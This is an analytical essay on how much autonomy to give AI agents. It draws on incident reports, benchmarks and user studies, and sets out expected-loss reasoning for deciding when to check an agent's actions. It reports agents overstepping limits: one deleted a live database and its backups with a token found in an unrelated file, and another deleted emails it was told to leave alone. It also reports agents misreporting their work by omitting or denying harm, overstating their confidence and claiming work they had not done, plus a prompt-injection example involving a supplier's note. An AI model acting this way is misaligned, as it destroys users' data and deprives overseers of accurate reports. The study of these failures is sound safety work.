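To judge whether people give agents too much freedom, we need to know how much they have lost through agents' mistakes. Usage logs rarely record this. But people whose agents have destroyed their work often describe the loss in public, and sometimes they also say what they had allowed the agent to do.

### Damaged and exposed files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software faults to developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290,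 then reviewed its labels.

Only 158 of the reports confirm that harm occurred. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. In the first two groups, 44% of cases involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

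Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Even a user who reads such a prompt carefully has almost no chance of catching the error.

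The 80 reports that mention auto-approve don't show that the setting is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of all the reports, while experienced Claude Code users auto-approve in over 40% of their sessions, so the setting may be no more common in the reports than in ordinary use. Some people may also have used auto-approve without mentioning it, so the true share could be higher than 28%.

In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the software had removed the instruction from the agent's context (the text the agent can draw on as it works) while shortening a long session to make room.

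### An inbox and a database

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost more than 200 emails in February 2026 when OpenClaw lost an instruction in this way. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had tried OpenClaw for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, where it performed well. She then connected it to her much larger main inbox, where it could delete real messages. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

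*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) reports that the agent compacted its context, lost the instruction and began deleting emails. Yue messaged it to stop, but she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on (Krebs on Security, 2026). Email services usually keep deleted emails for a while, so she may have been able to restore many of them.

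Yue sensibly tested the agent's error rate where little was at stake, on a small inbox, but the failure occurred while the agent was compacting its context to handle a large one. She also had good reason to expect to catch any mistake, because the agent was supposed to wait for her. But the instruction to wait existed only as text in the conversation, and it was lost when the context was compacted.

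The second case involved access that the owner didn't know he had granted. In April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. When the agent found mismatched login details, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

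The agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back, but warns that parts of the story rely on the agent's own explanation.

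As far as Crane knew, the worst likely outcome was a broken test system. But his customers' businesses were also at risk, since some of them can't operate without the software. He could probably have found out beforehand what the token could access and where the backups were stored, but he had little reason to check because the task was routine and in a test environment.

### Wasted time and unexpected bills

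Most failures are far less dramatic. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) and reporting work the agent hadn't done (10.3%). In another 7.5%, the agent acted outside the task. The definition of delegation failure is broad enough to also cover the "delegation regret" of the students whose agent emailed a professor without a preview.

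The researchers then described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered them. Each person judged five categories.

| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Claiming too much certainty | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
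| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 categories, how often people wrote about a failure had no detectable relationship to how many participants had experienced it. Unprompted recall was also a poor guide, since only about half of the people asked described a specific failure, and the failures they named didn't match the ones they later recognised.

Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. The low figure for exposed information is therefore hard to interpret, because some of the other 13 people may have had a leak without knowing it.

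Survey respondents who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than did those who only thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them that the loss is usually small. But the survey included only people who still used agents, so it left out anyone who had stopped after a disaster.

Ma and colleagues studied everyday use of OpenClaw using 73,093 first-person Reddit posts written between late January and late April 2026. They had a language model label what mattered to the user in each post and whether the user got it. Of the 44,767 posts that described an outcome, 15.5% were about the money and computing resources the agent used, 4.3% about the work of supervising the agent, and 2.3% about risks to data or systems.

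In about two thirds of the posts about money and resources, users didn't get what mattered to them. One user was paying for 48 automatic checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled. Another complained that the agent kept interrupting to ask permission for things they had already told it to do. Both count toward c, the cost of time and checking.

The posts about risk mostly described access that users had granted, not harm they had suffered, which suggests that at least some people think about the possible loss before anything goes wrong. But Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people, so a few prolific users could have influenced the figures.

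### Why incident counts give no error rate

Incident reports can't give an error rate, because they cover only some failures and don't count total attempts. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 public records in *The Agent Incident Registry* and warn that these can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. People seldom report a safeguard that worked, and one prolific security researcher or company can add many records. The same limit applies in aviation, where NASA says its voluntary safety reports can't show how often problems occur.

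The registry has too few cases from ordinary use or real attacks to show whether autonomy affects how often harm occurs. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems describe actual harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. This comparison is misleading because most of the records about assistants are researchers' demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which rarely involve a victim. In ordinary use or real attacks, harm occurred in 30 of 33 cases with fully autonomous systems and 6 of 7 with assistants.

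Dramatic losses are also over-represented in the reports. Tang and colleagues analysed coding sessions for developers' objections and found 1,372 failures that damaged code or systems, of which only 11 (0.8%) were hard to reverse. In the 290 reports, 40% of cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss. The two studies define damage differently, and a password leak can't be undone, but the gap is so large that it probably also arises because people have little reason to post about mistakes they quickly fixed.

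Reports can also be wrong about the cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked 253 reported incidents against more detailed sources, corrected 76, and found two that the more detailed sources contradicted. In one of those two, a headline blamed an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster blamed human error.

Many reports also leave out what the user had allowed the agent to do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) and found that reports rarely document approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently. A reader often can't tell whether the user ignored a warning, never saw one or had set a limit that the agent broke.

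### Adding measured failure rates

For programming, Tang and colleagues' logs provide the missing denominator of 20,574 sessions. Developers objected to 16,118 failures in those sessions. The table below combines real counts with invented costs.

| Result of the failure | Failures | Per 1,000 sessions | Assumed cost of each | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost effort or trust only | About 14,590 | 709 | $5 | $3.55 |
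| Damage that was easy to reverse | 1,361 | 66 | $20 | $1.32 |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1.07 |

With these costs, the minor failures account for most of the expected loss. The 11 worst failures would have to cost about $9,100 each to match all the others combined. The main reason to limit an agent on a hobby project may therefore be the time spent correcting it, but one severe failure could cost far more than $9,100 at a company whose customers depend on its database.

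The estimate for severe failures is uncertain because it depends on 11 cases, and the model that labelled severity agreed with human experts only 64% of the time. The logs also omit failures that nobody noticed. They describe supervised work, in which developers often corrected the agent before it did any damage, so an agent working alone could do more damage.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overreach in controlled tests, running four coding agents about 7,500 times on 500 harmless tasks that contained traps. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder where an old file looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of some passwords. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent did so in 5.4% to 27.7%.

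The product mattered more than the model. With the same Claude model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. Users also have some control over p through how they word the request. In a paired test, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't spell out what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it did. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a careless agent would overreach.

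Wang, Alam and colleagues tested whether current agents would repeat real incidents. They built 108 simulations, each with the hazard that the original report blamed, and matching versions of nearly all of them without the hazard. Five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

One simulation recreated a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In the simulation, running the project's tests would wipe the live data. The models wiped it in about half of the runs. The researchers also tested the commercial products Codex and Claude Code, three times each. Neither deleted the data, and both asked for permission.

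These results give the chance of harm once a hazard is present. The chance of harm per task also depends on how many tasks contain a hazard, which none of these studies measured. Suppose one in 1,000 tasks contains a hazard, and the hazard leads to harm a quarter of the time. If the damage costs $5,000, the expected loss is $1.25 per task. A 50-cent check that catches 90% of errors would be worthwhile, since it would cut the total, including the check, to about 63 cents. If a backup reduces the damage to $100, the expected loss is 2.5 cents, so the check would cost more than it saves.

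### What users could have known

Users have difficulty learning the chance of an error from experience. In the simulations, differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained 2%. An agent's good record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a task with a different hazard, as Yue found when she switched her agent to a different inbox.

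Agents also gave little warning before causing harm and did not reliably report it afterwards. In 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of those runs it had already read something that revealed the hazard. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message. Users who rely on such messages will underestimate how often the agent fails.

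The size of the possible loss is often easier to find out, because it depends on the user's own files, accounts and backups. Crane misjudged it, but the facts he needed were about his company's own systems. Other losses, such as the harm a stranger might do with a leaked password, are harder to predict.

The people who turned on auto-approve knew that no approval prompt would give them a chance to stop a mistake. Zhong and colleagues say these users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. If 300 prompts take five seconds each, skipping them saves 25 minutes, or about $8 for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour. That saving can justify the risk if the agent can reach only a recently backed-up project, but it may not if the agent can also reach the only copy of the user's personal documents. The user can check whether another copy exists without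 knowing the agent's error rate.

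## What calibrated delegation would look like

If an agent errs with probability p and each error causes a loss of S, a check that catches a share d of errors reduces the expected loss by pdS. A check that costs c is therefore worthwhile when S is greater than c/(pd). For example, if the agent errs 1% of the time and a 50-cent check catches 90% of errors, the check is worthwhile when an error would lose more than about $56.

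Approval fatigue raises this threshold because a tired person catches fewer errors. The table uses the same 1% error rate and 50-cent cost per check. For comparison, a $2,000 transfer has an expected cost of $20 if nobody checks the agent and $15 if the person makes the transfer by hand.

| Share of errors the person catches | Smallest loss worth checking for | Expected cost of a checked $2,000 transfer |
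|---|---|---|
| 90% | $56 | $2.50 |
| 30% | $167 | $14.50 |
| 13.6% | $368 | $17.78 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $19.50 |

At 30%, using the agent with a check is barely better than making the transfer by hand, and below 27.5% it is worse.

The two lowest rates come from a study of coding agents. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than they are at work because their own files were never at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default.

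A prompt takes time to answer, and it may also make the person less attentive to later prompts. If fatigue explains the whole fall from 17% to 5%, the earlier prompts add $2.40 to the expected loss on a later $2,000 transfer.

### A policy for a household agent

People can use the break-even to choose settings for whole kinds of action instead of judging each action separately. For a household agent, the settings might look like this.

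| Kind of action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting files, drafting messages, filling a cart | Act freely, with a separate backup | A mistake costs only the repair |
| Buying things | Act freely up to $50 a purchase and $500 a month | The caps limit the loss at any error rate |
| Sending or publishing anything | Show a preview first | Nobody can reliably recall it |
| Reading private data | Only what the task needs, until it ends | The agent can't leak what it can't read |
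| Permanent deletion, new payees, contracts | Ask every time and state the consequence | These are rare and can be costly |

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions in a month: 362 that someone can undo, 20 purchases averaging $20, 12 outgoing messages, 4 larger purchases and 2 permanent deletions. The policy produces 18 prompts, which cost $9 in attention, while approving every action would cost $200. Checking the 20 small purchases as well would cost another $10 and reduce their expected loss from $4 to 40 cents.

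Letting an agent act freely on reversible tasks is safe only if someone notices a mistake in time and the backup survives it. PocketOS's backups did not survive. A cap on each purchase isn't enough to limit spending, since forty payments of $50 add up to $2,000. Previews are worthwhile at lower stakes for messages than for other tasks, because agents can easily misjudge what a person wants to say. At a 5% error rate, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would lose at least about $11.

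Claude Code's auto mode works in a similar way. As Anthropic describes it, the agent can edit files inside a project without review, because version control makes the edits easy to inspect and reverse. A second model reviews riskier actions, including most commands. In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In the later study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

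An automatic reviewer also changes what a person should check. If it removes 89% of errors and the person still catches 90% of the rest, the person's threshold rises from $56 to about $500. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer would have allowed. At that rate, the threshold would be about $8,800. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

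These tests all involved programming, and the household policy as a whole is untested. Companies should probably offer such settings as defaults, since people who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment blocked less overreach than those who didn't.

### Starting with an unknown error rate

A new user doesn't know p, but can estimate it from small trials. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with an agent's published success rate and updating the estimate after each success or failure.

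Suppose a cautious person treats a new agent as if it had already made one error in ten attempts. With p at 10%, only purchases below about $5.60 should go unchecked. After 40 purchases without an error, the record counts as one error in 50, and the limit rises to $28. After 90, it counts as one in 100, and the limit is $56. If one of those 90 purchases had been an error, the record would count as two in 100, and the limit would be $28.

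This works only if the trials resemble the later tasks, and Yue's test inbox didn't resemble the real one. A new version of the agent may also behave differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency, robustness to changed conditions and predictability from capability, and warns that more capable systems aren't automatically more reliable. A user should therefore lower the limit again after a major update.

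When a person can't determine p from trials, they can still limit the worst case. An agent that can spend only from a $200 prepaid card can't spend more than $200, however often it errs. If it saves $250 worth of time over a year, the person comes out ahead even if it wastes the whole balance once. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners similarly advise organisations to introduce agents incrementally, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their access.

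### What permission systems offer

Current tools make such a policy hard to set up. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The proposals had three main aims: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Each aim appeared in eleven or twelve proposals, but no proposal fully achieved all three.

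Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Without that option, people can't start with tight limits and relax them as they learn how often the agent errs.

The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for the remote browser it operates. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had chosen "Needs approval". The household policy would allow this because a draft is easy to delete, but someone who had asked for a prompt would reasonably expect one. The desktop agent Claude Cowork had no setting for withdrawing access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access. The companies may have changed these products since.

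*AC4A* (2026) describes a research system that comes closer to limiting data access by task. A user can type that the agent may see the calendar for July, then review the permission the system generates. But permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't end the agent's access if another covers the same data. Michael and Roesner also note that the system relies on the makers of outside tools to enforce its limits.

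### Prompts that state the consequence

A prompt can also fail by leaving out the fact that makes an action harmful. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable.

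One alternative prompt repeats the user's original limit, shows the exact action, describes the action's consequence in a sentence or two, and links to the records that support that description. A study compared it with three other prompts. Twenty volunteers used each prompt to judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved safe requests | Median time |
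|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's limit and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The difference between the last two prompts, which contained the same facts, could be due to chance. Neither worked better than the other for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

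The results suggest when the consequence prompt is worth the extra time. If a person's time is worth $20 an hour, the prompt costs about 9 cents more per request than the short description, and it catches another 31% of unsafe requests. If 1% of requests are unsafe, the prompt is worth using when the loss would be more than about $30. It also made people refuse slightly more safe requests, and if each of those refusals costs a dollar, the threshold rises to about $49. Real thresholds may be higher, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people may be less attentive when unsafe requests are rare.

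### Letting the agent decide when to ask

Software could calculate when to interrupt for a check. Zhou and colleagues built a program that schedules checks during a long task. For each possible time of the next check, it adds up the time needed to confirm the work and the expected time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule that takes the least total time.

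In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule of checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when the error came late. The program counts only time, so it treats a wrong payment as no worse than any other mistake that takes as long to redo. The researchers suggest including losses other than time and requiring a check before high-stakes actions.

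Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart. But the simulated agent had only about a 34% chance of getting all eight shopping steps right, so the schedule included more checks than they expected. Participants seem to have judged by the stakes or the apparent difficulty and given too little weight to the error rate.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agent considers the stakes when deciding whether to ask the user a question. It estimates how much an answer would improve its choice and asks only if the improvement is worth more than the question costs. Suppose a question costs 50 cents, there is a 20% chance that a traveller doesn't want the morning flight, and changing a wrong booking costs $100. A question that settles the matter is worth $20, so the agent should ask. If changing the booking costs only $2, the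 question is worth 40 cents, so the agent should book without asking.

This method matched or beat every alternative, including hand-tuned confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 test conditions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a limit on how many questions an agent may ask and a larger penalty for demanding or poorly justified ones.

Calculating when to ask helps only if agents respond to the right features of a task. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios in which the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios included 48 pairs designed to differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moved a generated image to the trash or deleted it permanently.

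| Change in the scenario | Change in how often models acted (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for the action | −78 to −100 |
| Nobody could undo the action | −17 to −63 |
| The stakes were higher | 0 to −65 |
| Other people would see the result | +2 to −17 |

Most models became more cautious when expected loss rose, but how much more varied widely. They hardly responded to whether other people would see the result, although students in the earlier experiment strongly wanted to preview an email to their professor. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs testing them also changed something else.

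Pochampally also compared the models' choices with the majority view of three computer science students. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where the students would have acted. Agreement with the students was a poor test of calibration. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with them most often, but higher stakes never changed how often it acted. A simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, although its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

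All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool version also didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to ask, the models applied the rules correctly at least 97% of the time. Users should therefore spell out their limits instead of relying on the agent's judgement. Where the possible loss is large, the software should also enforce those limits, because an agent can lose a written instruction, as Yue's did.

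### Agents' reports of their own confidence

Agents often greatly overestimate their own chance of success, so asking them is not a reliable way to find p. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked another agent built on the same model how likely the finished code was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
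|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models are no longer current, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), from October, also found that agents overestimate their results on average.

Overconfidence of this size can reverse a delegation decision. Suppose a completed task is worth $50, doing it by hand takes $20 worth of effort, and the agent charges $5. The user should delegate if the chance of success is above 70%, so a user who trusts a report of 73% would delegate. If the true chance is 35%, delegating is worth $12.50 on average, compared with $30 for doing the task by hand.

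Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that confidence scores can help rank cases, but that someone must adjust them against real results before using them as probabilities. In Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviews, even the ranking was weak. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the reviewer would rate the correct one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

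Incentives can distort the reports further. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a model played an agent that earned a fee whenever a user delegated to it. When the researchers told it that it would probably fail a task, it still claimed high confidence 56% of the time. On real maths questions, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy rose from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points when it played for fees. Companies should therefore estimate p from how often similar tasks have failed.

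### Scoring a person's calibration

Researchers could use logs to score how well a person's choices follow the break-even. For each action, they would estimate pdS − c, the net value of checking it, without knowing what the person did or how the action turned out. It would count as too much autonomy to leave an action unchecked when this value is positive, and as too much caution to check it when the value is negative. The size of the value would give the expected loss from either mistake.

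In the invented examples, leaving one $2,000 transfer unchecked is a $17.50 mistake. Checking a $5 grocery order wastes 27.5 cents, so checking 60 of them wastes $16.50, almost as much as leaving that one transfer unchecked.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a common method that counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. This method penalises people for taking a sensible risk that happens to turn out badly. Scoring expected loss avoids the problem because it depends on what the person could have known beforehand.

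A person can check the right number of an AI agent's actions but choose the wrong ones. If 10 of 100 actions deserve checking, someone who checks 10 at random will miss nine of them on average. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to distinguish between the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

Because S is partly private, researchers should compare each person's choices only with that person's other choices. They should test whether the person checks more actions as the estimated value of checking rises.

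Researchers could estimate p from failure rates on other users' similar tasks, S by asking users in advance how bad various outcomes would be, and d by planting errors and measuring how often users catch them. They should leave out settings that a user never chose, and shouldn't count an instant click on "approve" as a check. Logs omit tasks that people never gave to the agent, so they understate excess caution. Asking people to spend a week recording which tasks they did by hand, and why, would help fill that gap.

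### Objections to expected loss

Some people object that privacy and dignity can't be priced. Hossain and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which holds that information should flow in ways that suit its context. A patient may want a doctor to see a test result but not an employer, so a single value for "medical data" would be wrong. An expected-loss calculation can account for this by using a separate S for each recipient. Suppose letting an agent read someone's therapy notes would save $5 worth of time and have a 0.1% chance of causing a leak. Refusing access fits any S above $5,000, and many people would value their privacy at more than that.

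Dignity is harder to include in expected loss, because a person may object to an AI deciding on parole however accurate it is. People can first set firm limits on delegating such decisions, then use expected loss to choose among the remaining options. A researcher scoring their calibration shouldn't count these limits as excess caution, because the objection isn't about errors.

Another objection is that one fault can hit many users at once. Suppose a million people each have a 0.1% chance per year of losing $2,000. The expected total loss is $2 million a year whether the errors are independent or all come from one bad update. With independent errors, about 1,000 people lose money in a typical year, and a company could refund them. With a shared fault, there is a 0.1% chance each year that everyone loses money, for a total of $2 billion. If the company can't pay that, users who counted on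 a refund lose more than they expected.

Users can account for this by assuming a larger S, but they can't prevent the fault. Companies can reduce the risk by releasing updates gradually and limiting total payments across all accounts. Having a different model review each action may help less than it seems, because different models can make the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models from three companies to predict whether they would succeed at each task before starting it, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

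The last objection is that calculating takes effort. But a person needs to do it only once for each kind of action, and a company can do most of it for them. Rough figures are also good enough in most cases. Someone who thinks p is 1% when it is really 2% will skip some worthwhile checks, but this costs at most 50 cents per action, the price of a check. Someone who makes the opposite mistake wastes at most 25 cents per action. But if p is a hundred times higher than the person believes, leaving an action just below the $56 threshold unchecked costs up to $49.50, so caps on spending and access are most useful where p is least certain.
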